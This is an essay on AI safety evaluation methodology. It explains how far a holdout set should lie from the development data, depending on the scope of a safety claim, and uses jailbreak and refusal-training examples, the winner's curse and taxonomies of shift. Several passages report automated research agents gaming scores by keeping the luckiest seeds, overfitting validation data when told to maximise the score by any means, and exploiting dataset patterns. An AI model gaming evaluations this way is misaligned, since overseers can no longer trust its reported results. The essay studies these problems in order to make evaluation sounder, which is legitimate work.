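# Matching the distance of a holdout to the scope of a safety claim

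## Development sets, holdouts and three kinds of safety claim

A holdout is test material that developers withhold while building a model or method. Researchers in statistics and machine learning use holdouts to find out whether a system has learned something general or has only fitted the examples used to build it. In AI safety, holdouts support claims such as that a language model refuses to help with a crime, or that a training method makes models resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

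The development set is everything that someone used to build, tune or select the model or method. If a team runs five benchmarks every evening and keeps the version with the best average, those benchmarks belong to the development set, even though no model trained on them.

In the textbook workflow, a team uses the final test set once. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) point out in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that in practice researchers reuse the same benchmarks for years and use each result to guide the next experiment. This can cause overfitting, where a score improves on the data in use but improves less, or not at all, on other data.

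### Why a development score runs high

In an invented example, a team wants a model to refuse harmful requests and measures refusals on 100 prompts. The true refusal rate over all prompts of that kind is 80%. A single measurement on 100 prompts typically misses the true rate by about four points, as often above as below. The team then tries four variants of its training, each with the same true rate of 80%, and reports the best score. On average, that score will be about 84%. With 16 variants it will be about 87%, and with 150 about 90%.

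Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected maximum of several independent draws from a normal distribution as 1.03 standard errors above the mean for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. The standard error in the example is four points. Real variants resemble one another and their random errors are partly shared, so the true inflation would be smaller than in the example but still positive.

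When models are ranked by measured score, the top score tends to be too high, even though each score taken alone is right on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the expected value of the winner's measured score minus the winner's true score. The paper compares 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, and estimates that the leading score of 79.2% is about 0.9 points too high. Of the 13 record-breaking improvements on that leaderboard in 2025, 7 were smaller than this. Keeping the benchmark private does not help, because the bias comes from sampling noise, which private benchmarks also have. Adding items reduces the bias slowly, with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many.

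So far the variants came from a fixed list, but the error can grow faster when each new attempt depends on the scores of earlier ones. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the possible error for a fixed list of k models and a holdout of n items grows roughly as the square root of log(k)/n, but when the choices depend on earlier scores, it can grow as fast as the square root of k/n. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) derives this second rate from a simple strategy that resembles selectively combining many models. Going from 10 attempts to 1,000 multiplies the first quantity by about 1.7 and the second by 10. Familiar remedies such as cross-validation, which rotates the same data between training and testing, do not solve the problem, according to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Before the reusable-holdout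 techniques proposed in that paper, the only known safe approach was to collect a fresh holdout each time.

The best score among many methods tends to overstate how good that method is, and AI agents that do research have made this old statistical worry urgent again. A human team might try a dozen ideas in a month, while automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and score alignment experiments in a loop, get through hundreds. The headline result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the paper calls it "biased upwards" for that reason. Agents can also exploit luck directly, as in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), where agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and built the next one on top of it. A raw score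 also can't distinguish a better algorithm from a memorised evaluation set, so in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) the experimenters scored the final solutions themselves, on a split the agents had never touched.

Overfitting is often smaller in practice than the theory allows. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in over one hundred competitions on the data-science site Kaggle and found little sign of serious overfitting. Bertran and colleagues let research agents run for up to several hundred iterations on eight datasets, and validation and holdout scores moved together throughout. However, their agents received only a score, and the validation sets held 5,000 examples or more. When the researchers gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result exceeded the holdout result by more than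 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

Selecting on a small set can inflate scores substantially. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever rewrite scored better. With 16 items to select on, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points; with 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A safety suite of a few hundred prompts is much closer in size to these sets than to the one with 5,000 examples.

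The cause of the overfitting is also in dispute. Earlier work on research agents had found that their medal rate in Kaggle-style competitions would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if the final submission had been chosen by test score instead of validation score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the reported overfitting to noisy evaluation, not memorised data. That may well be right, but selecting on noisy scores is what produces the winner's curse, and the paper's own remedy was to use one set of data for the search and another for the final choice.

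So far, the fresh items have been of the same kind as the old ones. A second gap appears when the items come from a different source, even a very similar one. Bertran and colleagues describe how Recht and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures. Improvements on the old sets mostly carried over to the new ones, but accuracy fell noticeably for all models. That drop matters little when choosing the better of two models, but it matters for safety claims, which usually concern the level of performance itself.

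### What a team can hold out

Prompts are the easiest part of a safety test to hold out, but a team can also hold out attacks, tasks, whole benchmarks, kinds of testing and models. For example, Chen and colleagues trained against three types of jailbreak (a string of adversarial characters, a role-play persona and a rewording of the request), and a team with the same three could develop against two and hold out the third. After developing on fixed benchmarks, Chen and colleagues also tested in a different way by running Petri, an audit in which one AI system holds an open-ended conversation with another to draw out bad behaviour. To hold out a model, a team develops its method on one target model (the model the method is applied to) and then tries the finished method on another.

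Whether something counts as a holdout depends on how it has been used, regardless of its name. If a team consults a "test set" ten times while choosing between methods, that set has become part of the development set. Chen and colleagues used a hidden benchmark to decide which method to send on to the audits, so they describe the benchmark as a validation set for that choice and the audits as the test.

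### One recipe, three results

The kind of holdout matters as much as how clean it is. In a second invented example, a team writes 1,000 prompts asking for help with fraud. It sets 200 aside at random and uses the other 800 to develop a training recipe that teaches Model A to refuse. Then it runs three tests.

| Holdout | What differs from development | Refusal rate | Question the result bears on |
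|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 prompts set aside, on Model A | The individual prompts | 96% | Does Model A refuse other prompts by the same writers? |
| 300 prompts collected from a fraud forum, on Model A | Source, wording, types of fraud | 81% | Does Model A refuse requests as fraudsters phrase them? |
| The same 200 prompts, with the recipe applied to Model B | The target model | 62% | Does the recipe work on a model that nobody tuned it for? |

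The three figures are consistent with one another, and the samples are too large for chance to explain the gaps. The original prompts reflected their writers' habits, and Model A learned to refuse requests that sound like those prompts. The recipe also had settings that suited Model A. But the 62% on Model B is not evidence that Model A is unsafe, and an excellent result on Model B would not have changed Model A's 81%.

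Real cases follow the same pattern. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* cites neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays. They did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on held-out X-rays from the first. No random split of the first hospital's images could have revealed this, however large or carefully guarded. Wen and colleagues' results also differed between a same-source split, new datasets and a production model.

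In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) review 257 papers from four decades of language-processing research. They conclude that how a team splits its data determines which form of generalisation it measures, that random splits can give optimistic estimates, and that no split suits every purpose.

### Three kinds of claim

Safety claims differ in scope, meaning the range of inputs, models and times they are said to cover. Three kinds of claim are common.

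A model claim is the claim that one fixed model behaves safely in a stated use. Developers make this claim when they release a model. They can test the model directly, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about what users and attackers will do with it.

A method claim is the claim that a fixed recipe for training models, or for detecting bad behaviour in them, works across current models of a stated kind. Researchers make this claim when they publish a method, since few readers care about the small model they used. In the fraud example, the claim depends on how well the recipe works on Model B, and then on Models C and D.

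A future-systems claim is the claim that a technique will still work on models that do not yet exist. A laboratory makes this claim, sometimes implicitly, when it plans to rely on today's technique for its next generation of systems. Wen and colleagues study how a weak model can supervise a stronger one because they worry that people will one day have to supervise models much smarter than themselves. No one can test on future models now, so any holdout for a future-systems claim is a stand-in for them.

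The same experiment can therefore be ample for one claim and nearly worthless for another.

### Near and far

Holdout distance is how much a holdout differs from the development set. Informally, the 200 prompts set aside at random are near, and the forum prompts are farther away. Model B is far in a different way, because the prompts come from the same source but the target model is entirely new. Each way in which a holdout differs from the development set is an axis of shift, and the distance needs to be stated separately for each axis.

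Researchers usually draw a cruder distinction. They call test material "in distribution" if it came from the same process as the development data, and "out of distribution" if it came from a different one. This usefully separates the random split, which mostly guards against luck and memorisation, from tests of more ambitious claims, but it puts very different tests under one label. The forum prompts and Model B are both out of distribution. Chen and colleagues use the phrase for a held-out benchmark, conversational audits and larger models, which are three quite separate tests. Plaut also distinguishes natural shifts, such as a change of hospital, from adversarial ones, where somebody is searching for the input that breaks the system.

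Readers also can't tell from the label how much is at stake. Plaut describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. By the end of training, the agent collected the coin about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin, which barely changed how the game looked, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. Two of the more elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar input did no better here than asking for help at random. A much larger visual change, such as new background colours, might have left the agent's behaviour intact.

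The opposite mistake is to trust a holdout just because it is labelled out of distribution. Wen and colleagues found that some of their agents' tricks, which exploited patterns in the maths and coding datasets, also worked on their out-of-distribution test data, because the patterns were still present despite a real shift in distribution.

Outsiders can also seldom tell where a language model's training distribution ends, because developers do not publish most of the training data. But a team knows, or can find out, what it used to develop its own method, so it can measure a holdout's distance from that development set. It can then go beyond calling the holdout "out of distribution" and say how far out it is and in which respects. How far the holdout must lie from the development set, and along which axes, depends on whether a pass is meant to support a claim about one model, about a method,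 or about systems that nobody has built yet.

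## Writing the claim down so that it fixes what to hold out

"Our recipe stops jailbreaks" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which models and jailbreaks it covers. A team has to write down the full claim before it can decide what to hold out.

### From a sentence to a specification

The team starts by listing the conditions under which it develops its method: the target model, the settings of the recipe, the topics and language of the harmful requests, the length of the conversations, the kinds of attack, and the date. It then separates the conditions the claim holds fixed, which must stay the same for the claim to apply, from those it generalises over, which can change while the claim is still meant to be true. For every condition that may change, the team writes down how far, for example "open chat models with 1 to 30 billion parameters" instead of "other models", and it also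 sets a pass mark for the claim.

Nearly every claim generalises beyond the individual prompts tested, because a model's refusal of those 600 sentences matters mainly as evidence of how it handles similar ones. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of guidance from the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The same percentage can estimate both, but it is a more uncertain estimate of generalized accuracy, so two models that differ significantly in benchmark accuracy may not differ significantly in generalized accuracy.

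The sorted list determines what to hold out. The holdout must differ from the development set at least as much as the claimed use does on every axis the claim generalises over, and it should match the development set on every axis the claim holds fixed. Let D be the development set, U the claimed use, H the holdout, and d the distance along one axis of shift. Then d(D, H) ≥ d(D, U) on each axis the claim generalises over, and d(D, H) is close to zero on each axis it holds fixed.

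Besides being far enough from the development data, the holdout has to differ from it in the same direction as the intended use does. A team that develops in English for use in Spanish learns little from a holdout in Japanese, even if Japanese is farther from English than Spanish is.

### A jailbreak recipe under each kind of claim

In an invented example, a team develops a recipe against jailbreaks on one open model (a model whose weights anyone can download) with 4 billion parameters. The recipe trains the model further on jailbroken requests paired with refusals. The development set has 600 harmful requests on eight topics, all single messages in English. The team wraps each request in one of the three kinds of jailbreak that Chen and colleagues trained against (adversarial characters, role-play and rewording). On 150 new prompts of the same kind, the jailbreak success rate falls from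 40% to 4%.

That result is compatible with at least three claims.

| Claim | Holds fixed | Generalises over | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model claim: in an English-language homework helper, the treated model complies with at most 5% of jailbroken requests | Weights, system prompt, language, the eight topics | Users' wording; conversations of up to 20 messages; kinds of jailbreak public at release | The same model in the same product, with requests by new writers, conversations of up to 20 messages and public kinds of jailbreak that the team never used |
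| Method claim: the recipe at least halves the success rate of the three kinds of jailbreak on current open chat models of 1 to 30 billion parameters | Recipe and settings, the three kinds of jailbreak, topics, language, single messages | Family and size of the target model | Fresh prompts of the same kinds, on several models from other families, some near 1 billion and some near 30 billion parameters, with no retuning |
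| Future-systems claim: the recipe will still halve jailbreak success on open chat models released up to 18 months after the team freezes it | Recipe, topics, language | Model generation; jailbreaks invented in the meantime | A stand-in: develop on models released before a cut-off date, freeze the recipe, then test on models released at least 18 months later, with jailbreaks published after the cut-off |

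The three holdouts can't be ranked on a single scale from near to far, because a holdout can be far in one respect and near in another. The holdout for the model claim is far in attacks and conversation length but includes only one model. The holdout for the method claim is far in target models but uses familiar attacks. A team that passed the method test on seven models still wouldn't know whether the homework helper withstands a long conversation.

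Small changes in the claim's wording move conditions from one column to another. If the team wants to claim that its recipe works against jailbreaks in general, the kinds of jailbreak must change as well as the target model. The team should then test new models with old attacks, old models with new attacks, and new models with new attacks. Only the last test matches the claim, but the other two help locate the cause if it fails. If the claim allows users to adjust the settings for each model, the adjustment procedure becomes part of the recipe, and each test model needs separate prompts for tuning and testing.

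The claim's pass mark also has to specify the number of attempts, and the holdout has to allow that many. Even at a 5% success rate per attempt, an attacker who tries 20 times succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, if the attempts are independent.

### Too near and too far

Suppose the team makes the method claim and offers the 4% as evidence. That figure comes from the one model on which the team tuned everything. It would have been about the same whether the recipe works on most open models or on no other, so it can't distinguish between the two. A larger holdout of the same kind would only make the figure more precise. Dhar and colleagues list this mismatch among the recurring complaints in language-processing research, and their review includes several cases in which an evaluation task supported a narrower claim than the one researchers had made about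 the model.

Ecologists train models on field measurements from scattered sites, then predict a value, such as forest biomass, for every point on a map. To test a model, they can hold out sites at random, or hold out whole regions so that the test sites lie far from the training sites. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) collects several comparisons that show how much this choice can matter. For a global map of nematodes (small soil worms), the model explained 46% of the variation under random holdouts and 19% under regional ones. For forest biomass in central Africa, the figure ranged from 14% to 53% depending on the test method. When field sites cluster in a few well-studied areas, random holdouts consistently make the map look more accurate than it is, because each test site is close to a training site and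 most of the map is not.

The opposite error gets less attention in AI safety. Suppose the team makes only the model claim, about its homework helper, and a critic finds that the recipe fails on a 30-billion-parameter coding agent that works in Korean. As with Model B in the fraud example, this failure is not evidence against the model in the claim, and a team that responded by withdrawing the treatment from its homework helper would be discarding a treatment that works. The critic also changed the model, the language and the task at once, so nobody can tell which change caused the failure.

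Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, show the same error in an experiment on 19 languages. Their models split words into meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". Liu and Dorr set aside some words at random as new data, then divided the rest into training and evaluation sets, either at random or adversarially, making the two sets as different as possible. With random division, the evaluation score was about the same as the score on the new words for all four types of model. With adversarial division, the evaluation score was much lower than the score on the new words, so anyone who relied on it would have underrated models that did well on new data.

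The two errors have different consequences. A pass on a holdout farther out than the claim requires usually supports the claim too, because performance tends to fall with distance (some theoretical error bounds also grow with it), though a distant holdout can happen to be easy. A failure on a holdout that far out neither supports nor refutes the claim. The distance in the claim is therefore the minimum for the holdout, and going far beyond it risks rejecting a sound method.

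### Precedents in medicine, psychology and driving

Medical statisticians have developed a rule similar to the matching rule for clinical prediction models, which calculate a patient's risk of some outcome. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) use the title term to mean estimating how well a model performs in the population and setting where doctors intend to use it. They complain that researchers often validate models on whatever dataset is convenient.

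Sperrin and colleagues' main example is T-MACS, a model that helps emergency departments diagnose heart attacks in patients with chest pain. If Hospital A in Manchester wants to use it, the right test is on a representative sample of Hospital A's patients, and results from other hospitals add little. If a hospital in London wants to use the same model, somebody has to test it there. For use across the UK, researchers need data from many UK hospitals and should look at how much performance varies between them. Low variation gives some confidence about hospitals outside the sample. Researchers have also tested T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand. Sperrin and colleagues consider these tests weak evidence for British use, even though they are very distant by the usual standards, because the patients were not from the population in which the model would be used.

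The three British cases resemble the distinction between a model claim and a method claim. A model intended for one hospital should be tested at that hospital, and a model intended for a class of hospitals should be tested on a sample from that class. The future-systems claim also has a counterpart, which is the gap in time between a model's validation and its use by doctors. Sperrin and colleagues call any difference between the tested and intended populations a "validation gap", and they point out that a gap in time always remains. When a gap is unavoidable, they recommend describing it, stating the assumptions needed to bridge it and, where the data permit, reweighting the test population to resemble the intended one.

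The paper makes a methodological argument and does not test whether targeted validation leads to better decisions. The analogy with AI is also limited, because people who write jailbreaks search for inputs on which a model fails, which patients do not do with a risk calculator.

Psychologists arrived at a similar idea because their papers often describe an experiment on a few dozen students and leave readers to assume that the result holds for everyone. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, propose that every empirical paper include a statement that identifies and justifies the populations to which the findings should apply. Besides people, "populations" here includes the experiment's materials, procedures and historical moment, which correspond fairly well to prompts, test methods and model generations. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, has since adopted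 the idea in its *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section*, whose first recommendation is to describe clearly the population to which the findings should apply.

Engineers of self-driving cars write such limits into the design as an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, traffic and area, under which an automated driving system is supposed to operate. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that specifying the domain is "part of the claim itself" and not a qualification to add after the evaluation. They think evaluators too often start from the data they happen to have. For example, California collected reports of how often human drivers had to take over from automated test cars. Companies chose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies, so a low rate of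 takeovers could reflect an easy route or a good system.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written specification of the capability, the amount of exposure over which to count failures, the deployment conditions, how evaluators record events, and who can access the data. They designed it for comparing deployed systems and acknowledge that nobody has tried it yet. But its entry on exposure points to the same problem as the 5% pass mark above, which is that a count of failures means little without the number of opportunities to fail.

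### Should tests always be as far away as possible?

Some people would reject matching. They would argue that nobody knows how a system will be used, so the only honest test is the most distant one a team can build. The evidence for their premise is strong. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with covid-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, its expected score in a new group could lie anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. Predictions can also become less accurate over time. When a study of heart surgery in Britain and Ireland began in 2001, a model called EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die in hospital, and 4.1% did. By the end of the study in 2011, it predicted 7.6%, and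 2.8% died.

Language models have a wider range of users than a surgical risk score, and some of those users are hostile. Even deliberately hard tests can be too easy. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) compares error estimates from several ways of splitting data with the error on newly collected samples, across seven language tasks. Random splits consistently underestimated the error on the new samples. Adversarial splits, which should be the hardest, still underestimated it in four of the seven tasks. This suggests that a team that carefully limits the distance of its holdout is likely to underestimate its model's error on new data.

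"As far as possible" has no stopping point. Every jailbreak recipe fails on some model, language or attack, so a team that took the advice literally would reject them all. In practice, the team would stop at whatever distance its budget allowed, and the meaning of a pass would depend on the budget.

Uncertainty about use is better stated in the claim, where readers can see it. If the developers of the homework helper can't predict who will talk to it, their claim has to generalise over users, so the matching rule requires a distant holdout on that axis. If the helper can't pass that test, they can restrict access and make a narrower claim about the people who still have it.

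The results from the seven language tasks are also evidence against treating distance as a goal in itself. The adversarial splits were as different as the available data allowed, but they still missed whatever made the new samples difficult. Van Calster and colleagues, who take the variability of real use seriously, recommend testing in many places, testing locally before adoption and monitoring performance afterwards, rather than testing in the most remote hospital.

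Distant tests do have two good uses. They can reveal an important condition that nobody thought to list, which then belongs in the next version of the claim. They are also useful when a release depends on the result and the team is unsure how different real use will be. The team should then risk making the test too distant rather than too close, because wrongly trusting the homework helper could give children dangerous instructions, which is worse than delaying it unnecessarily by some weeks. The balance is different for a researcher choosing which of twenty early ideas to pursue, since an excessively distant test may eliminate all twenty.

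### Is a random holdout enough?

Others take the opposite view, that a random holdout measures performance and distant tests measure something else. Wadoux and colleagues argue this for maps in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021). A random sample of locations from the mapped area, drawn with known probabilities, gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy without any assumptions about how neighbouring places resemble one another. Keeping test sites far from training sites makes the model extrapolate in the test when it would not have to in use. In their simulations, this badly overstated the error when the training sites were spread randomly over the map. The 19-language experiment supports this view, and Liu and Dorr also found that model rankings from random splits carried over to new data more consistently. Sperrin and colleagues accept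 that careful internal validation can be enough when the development data already represent the intended population.

All of this is correct and consistent with the matching rule, because in each case the random sample has to come from the population in the claim. Wadoux and colleagues want a random sample of the mapped area, not a random fraction of the data already in hand. Their simulation showed that random holdouts considerably overestimated the map's accuracy when training sites were clustered. Liu and Dorr drew their "new" words from the same word lists as the old ones because they could not find data from separate domains for these languages. Their result is good evidence about more words of the same kind, but weaker evidence about anything else.

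Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that researchers often mistake random splitting for a methodological strength. Researchers call the two halves of a dataset independent because no patient appears in both, but both halves come from the same source. If the dataset is small, splitting it also leaves too few patients to build a reliable model and too few to test it.

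For jailbreaks, whether a suitable random sample exists depends on the claim. The developers of the homework helper could sample real conversations from a limited trial. This would be an excellent holdout for ordinary use, but attackers might behave differently after the full release. For the method claim, the team could list all current open chat models between 1 and 30 billion parameters and draw ten at random, which would hold out models instead of 150 prompts. For the future-systems claim, there is no population to sample yet.

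Linnenbrink and colleagues propose a resolution to the map-makers' dispute that is very close to the matching rule. They treat prediction near the training sites and prediction in a wholly new region as two ends of a continuum, with most real maps in between, so the test should reproduce the situation in which the model will make its predictions. One technique chooses holdouts so that the distances from test sites to training sites resemble the distances from the rest of the map to the training sites. In their simulation of an area in the Amazon basin, random holdouts lay too close to the training sites in every scenario except the one with randomly spread sites, while regional holdouts lay too far away in every scenario except the one with a wholly new region. Both camps were therefore right about the cases they had in mind. The simulation covers a single landscape, and Linnenbrink helped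 to develop the technique, so independent comparisons would be welcome.

### Why the claim has to come before the results

A team that has seen its results can nearly always find a claim that fits them. Suppose a recipe has a one in two chance of working on any given open model, regardless of the model's visible features, and a team tests it on eight models. If the team names four of them in advance as the scope of its claim, the chance that all four pass is 1 in 16, or about 6%. Now suppose the team instead chooses the scope after seeing the results, using five features, such as size or age, that each divide the eight models into two groups of four. If each feature's groups are split evenly by every other feature, the chance that all the models in at least one group pass is about a third. The team could then sincerely report that its recipe works on that group, such as small models.

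This claim would read the same if the team had written it beforehand, so outsiders have difficulty checking claims that were narrowed after the fact. A team can also adjust the holdout to fit. Collins and colleagues warn that researchers can repeat a random split until they get an acceptable result, and they liken this to trying analyses until one is statistically significant.

Disagreements after a failure are equally hard to settle. If a second group tries the recipe on another model and it doesn't work, the original team can reply that the model was too unusual to count, a familiar argument in psychology. According to *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018), it is often impossible to determine afterwards whether a replication was direct, because people can interpret the differences in procedure flexibly. A statement of scope in the original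 article removes the ambiguity. Psychologists can write that statement after seeing their own results, as long as it precedes the replication. A safety team that tests its own claim needs to write the scope before it sees its results.

Official guidance on AI testing has adopted this principle. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, states that evaluators need to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. A precise definition, including what it leaves out, limits the claims that the results can support. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. Its document mainly concerns capability tests and explicitly excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, but the reasoning applies at least as well to jailbreaks, where there are more conditions to choose among after the test.

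Writing the claim even earlier, before development begins, also lets a team reserve the holdout it needs. A team that has tuned its recipe on every open model it could download has no unseen models left for a method claim. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about deployed systems, where information about exposure and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. The jailbreak team should therefore choose its test models and unused kinds of attack on the first day and keep them out of the nightly experiments. The team can later make a narrower claim if that seems more sensible, but it will need a new holdout, because the old results helped it choose the new claim.

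## Naming the ways a holdout differs

The statement "we tested our recipe out of distribution" is too vague to check, because almost any holdout differs from the development set in some way. A team could instead write "we developed on single messages and tested on conversations of 5 to 20 messages", which anyone with the data can check by counting the messages. A taxonomy of shifts, which lists the ways two datasets can differ, helps a team be this specific and notice conditions it would otherwise forget to mention.

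### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians classify shifts by what has changed in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. Suppose a team builds a filter that flags harmful messages sent to its homework helper. Let X be a message and Y its correct label, harmful or harmless. Let P_D and P_H be probabilities in the development set and the holdout.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so P_D(X) ≠ P_H(X), but P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the message, stays the same. This happens if the team develops the filter on English messages and students then write in Spanish. A request for a bomb recipe is harmful in both languages, but the filter may recognise it only in English.

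Label shift is a change in how common each label is, so P_D(Y) ≠ P_H(Y), while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose half of the development messages are harmful, and the filter flags 95% of harmful messages and 2% of harmless ones. About 98% of its flags are then correct. If only 1 in 1,000 real messages is harmful, 100,000 messages include 100 harmful ones. The filter recognises each kind of message as well as before, so it flags 95 of the harmful messages and 1,998 harmless ones, but fewer than 5% of its flags are now correct.

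Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input, written P_D(Y|X) ≠ P_H(Y|X). A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller may be harmless in a tool for hospital pharmacists and worth flagging in a homework helper for children. A filter developed for the pharmacists' tool would let the question through in the homework helper, even if it correctly identified what the question was about.

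These definitions require everything else to stay fixed, which seldom happens. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, drop that requirement because several shifts often occur together and one can cause another. In their example, sleep apnea researchers compared patients at sleep clinics with people from the general population who matched them on every measured characteristic. Predictions still did not perform equally well in the two groups, because doctors had referred the patients partly for reasons that nobody had recorded.

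Each kind of shift needs a different check. A team can detect covariate shift by comparing the messages alone, but for label shift it has to estimate how many are harmful. For concept shift, someone has to relabel messages under the rules of the new setting, because a safety team that applies its old labelling rules to a new product will miss the shift. Wan and colleagues warn that concept shift is hard to identify and may not be detectable from the data without clinical knowledge.

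The three statistical kinds are less useful for method claims. In the fraud example, the recipe produced a 96% refusal rate on Model A and 62% on Model B. The 200 prompts and their correct responses were the same for both models, so there was no shift of any kind in the prompts. A statistician could include the target model in X and call the change a covariate shift, but that term would also cover a new topic or a new language, and readers need to know which of these changed.

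### Lists from medicine and language research

Medical researchers have long used more concrete names. In *Assessing the generalizability of prognostic information*, Justice, Covinsky and Berlin (1999) observe that the accuracy of systems that predict the course of an illness is commonly limited to one historical period, place, method, spectrum of disease or length of follow-up. All five have rough counterparts in jailbreak testing.

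| Limit | Change in a medical test | Rough counterpart in a jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Patients from other years | Models and jailbreaks released later |
| Place | Patients from other regions | Other model families, or users of another product |
| Method | Another way of collecting the data | Another grader, or another rule for what counts as a successful jailbreak |
| Disease spectrum | Milder or more severe cases | Less or more dangerous requests |
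| Follow-up | Shorter or longer observation | Longer conversations, or more attempts per request |

A holdout can differ in the method used to measure results, which safety teams can easily overlook. If the same AI grader decides what counts as a refusal in both the development set and the holdout, any systematic mistake it makes will affect both results, and they will agree because they share that mistake.

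Justice and colleagues distinguish reproducibility, which is accuracy on new patients from the same population, from transportability, which is accuracy on patients from a different but plausibly related population. They also arrange tests in a hierarchy, which Medical Algorithms, an online reference, summarises as six levels. Level 0 uses a split of patients at one location. The intermediate levels include tests on later patients at the same location, at a second location and at several locations. At level 5, multiple groups run tests at multiple locations over multiple time intervals.

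Levels like these are easy to report, but they leave out which limits a test varied. A test at five hospitals counts as multi-site even if all five treat equally sick patients. Justice and colleagues also state a looser principle that seems safer to borrow: a system is more likely to work in an untested setting if it has proved accurate in many diverse ones.

Papers also define the general terms differently. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* uses "generalisability" when the target population contains the development population, as when researchers develop a model in Manchester's hospitals for use in all UK hospitals. It uses "transportability" when the two populations are separate, as when the same model is used in primary care. Ramspek, Jager and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of prognostic models*, treat the two words as synonyms,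 while Justice and colleagues treat transportability as one part of generalizability. Naming both populations, as in "developed in Manchester hospitals, tested in UK primary care", avoids this ambiguity.

Ramspek and colleagues also complain that many papers present close resemblance between test and development patients as an advantage. A test on such similar patients can only show reproducibility. A team that names its axes can spot this mistake, because the holdout and development entries will match on every axis.

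In language research, the GenBench taxonomy (Hupkes et al., 2023) describes a test of generalisation by five attributes: the motivation for the test, the type of generalisation (across languages or tasks, for example), the statistical type of shift, the source of the shift (natural or constructed), and its locus, meaning the stages of training and testing between which it occurs. The locus matters for language models because they are trained in several stages. For example, a jailbreak can be new to the team's recipe and still have appeared many times in the text the developer first trained the model on.

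### What GENIES found

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, applied a taxonomy on a large scale. They studied reward models, which developers use to score other AI systems' responses when training those systems. Each reward model learned from one dataset to pick which of two responses followed an instruction better, and was then tested on a different dataset. They built 69 of these shifts between datasets, in eight categories. The models, from the LLaMA family with up to 30 billion parameters, are now old, but the design is still useful.

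Six of the categories contain large shifts in skill, response quality, difficulty, similarity to the model's pretraining text, encoding (such as language) and context. The other two contain shifts that test for particular mistakes. "Unwanted personas" includes responses that repeat human misconceptions or flatter the user. "Spurious cues" covers features that happened to accompany the better response during training, such as brevity.

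A low score after a shift has two possible explanations: the training may have failed to carry over, or the model may never have been able to do the new task. To separate them, Clymer and colleagues also trained the model on up to 650 examples of the new task and used the resulting accuracy as a ceiling, which they call target-tuned capability. If S is the accuracy after training only on the original data and T is this ceiling, then

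elicitation = S / T.

Suppose a reward model trained on English scores 68% on Korean. If training on Korean examples would raise that only to 72%, elicitation is 68/72, or 94%, and the main problem is that the model knows little Korean. If it would raise the score to 95%, elicitation is 72%, and much of the problem is that the English training did not transfer. Guessing between two responses gives 50% accuracy, so even a useless method would have an elicitation of about 53% in the second case. Clymer and colleagues therefore also report (S − Z)/T, where Z is the original model's accuracy before the extra training.

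Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is imperfect. Training on the new task can teach the model new skills, and the model can exploit accidental cues in the new data. They made cleaned versions of some datasets to remove such cues.

The models generalised well across many large shifts. After training on Python programming questions, the 30-billion-parameter model judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. Training on easy visual pattern puzzles gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones. A team might have concluded from these results alone that the model had learned to recognise whether a response follows instructions.

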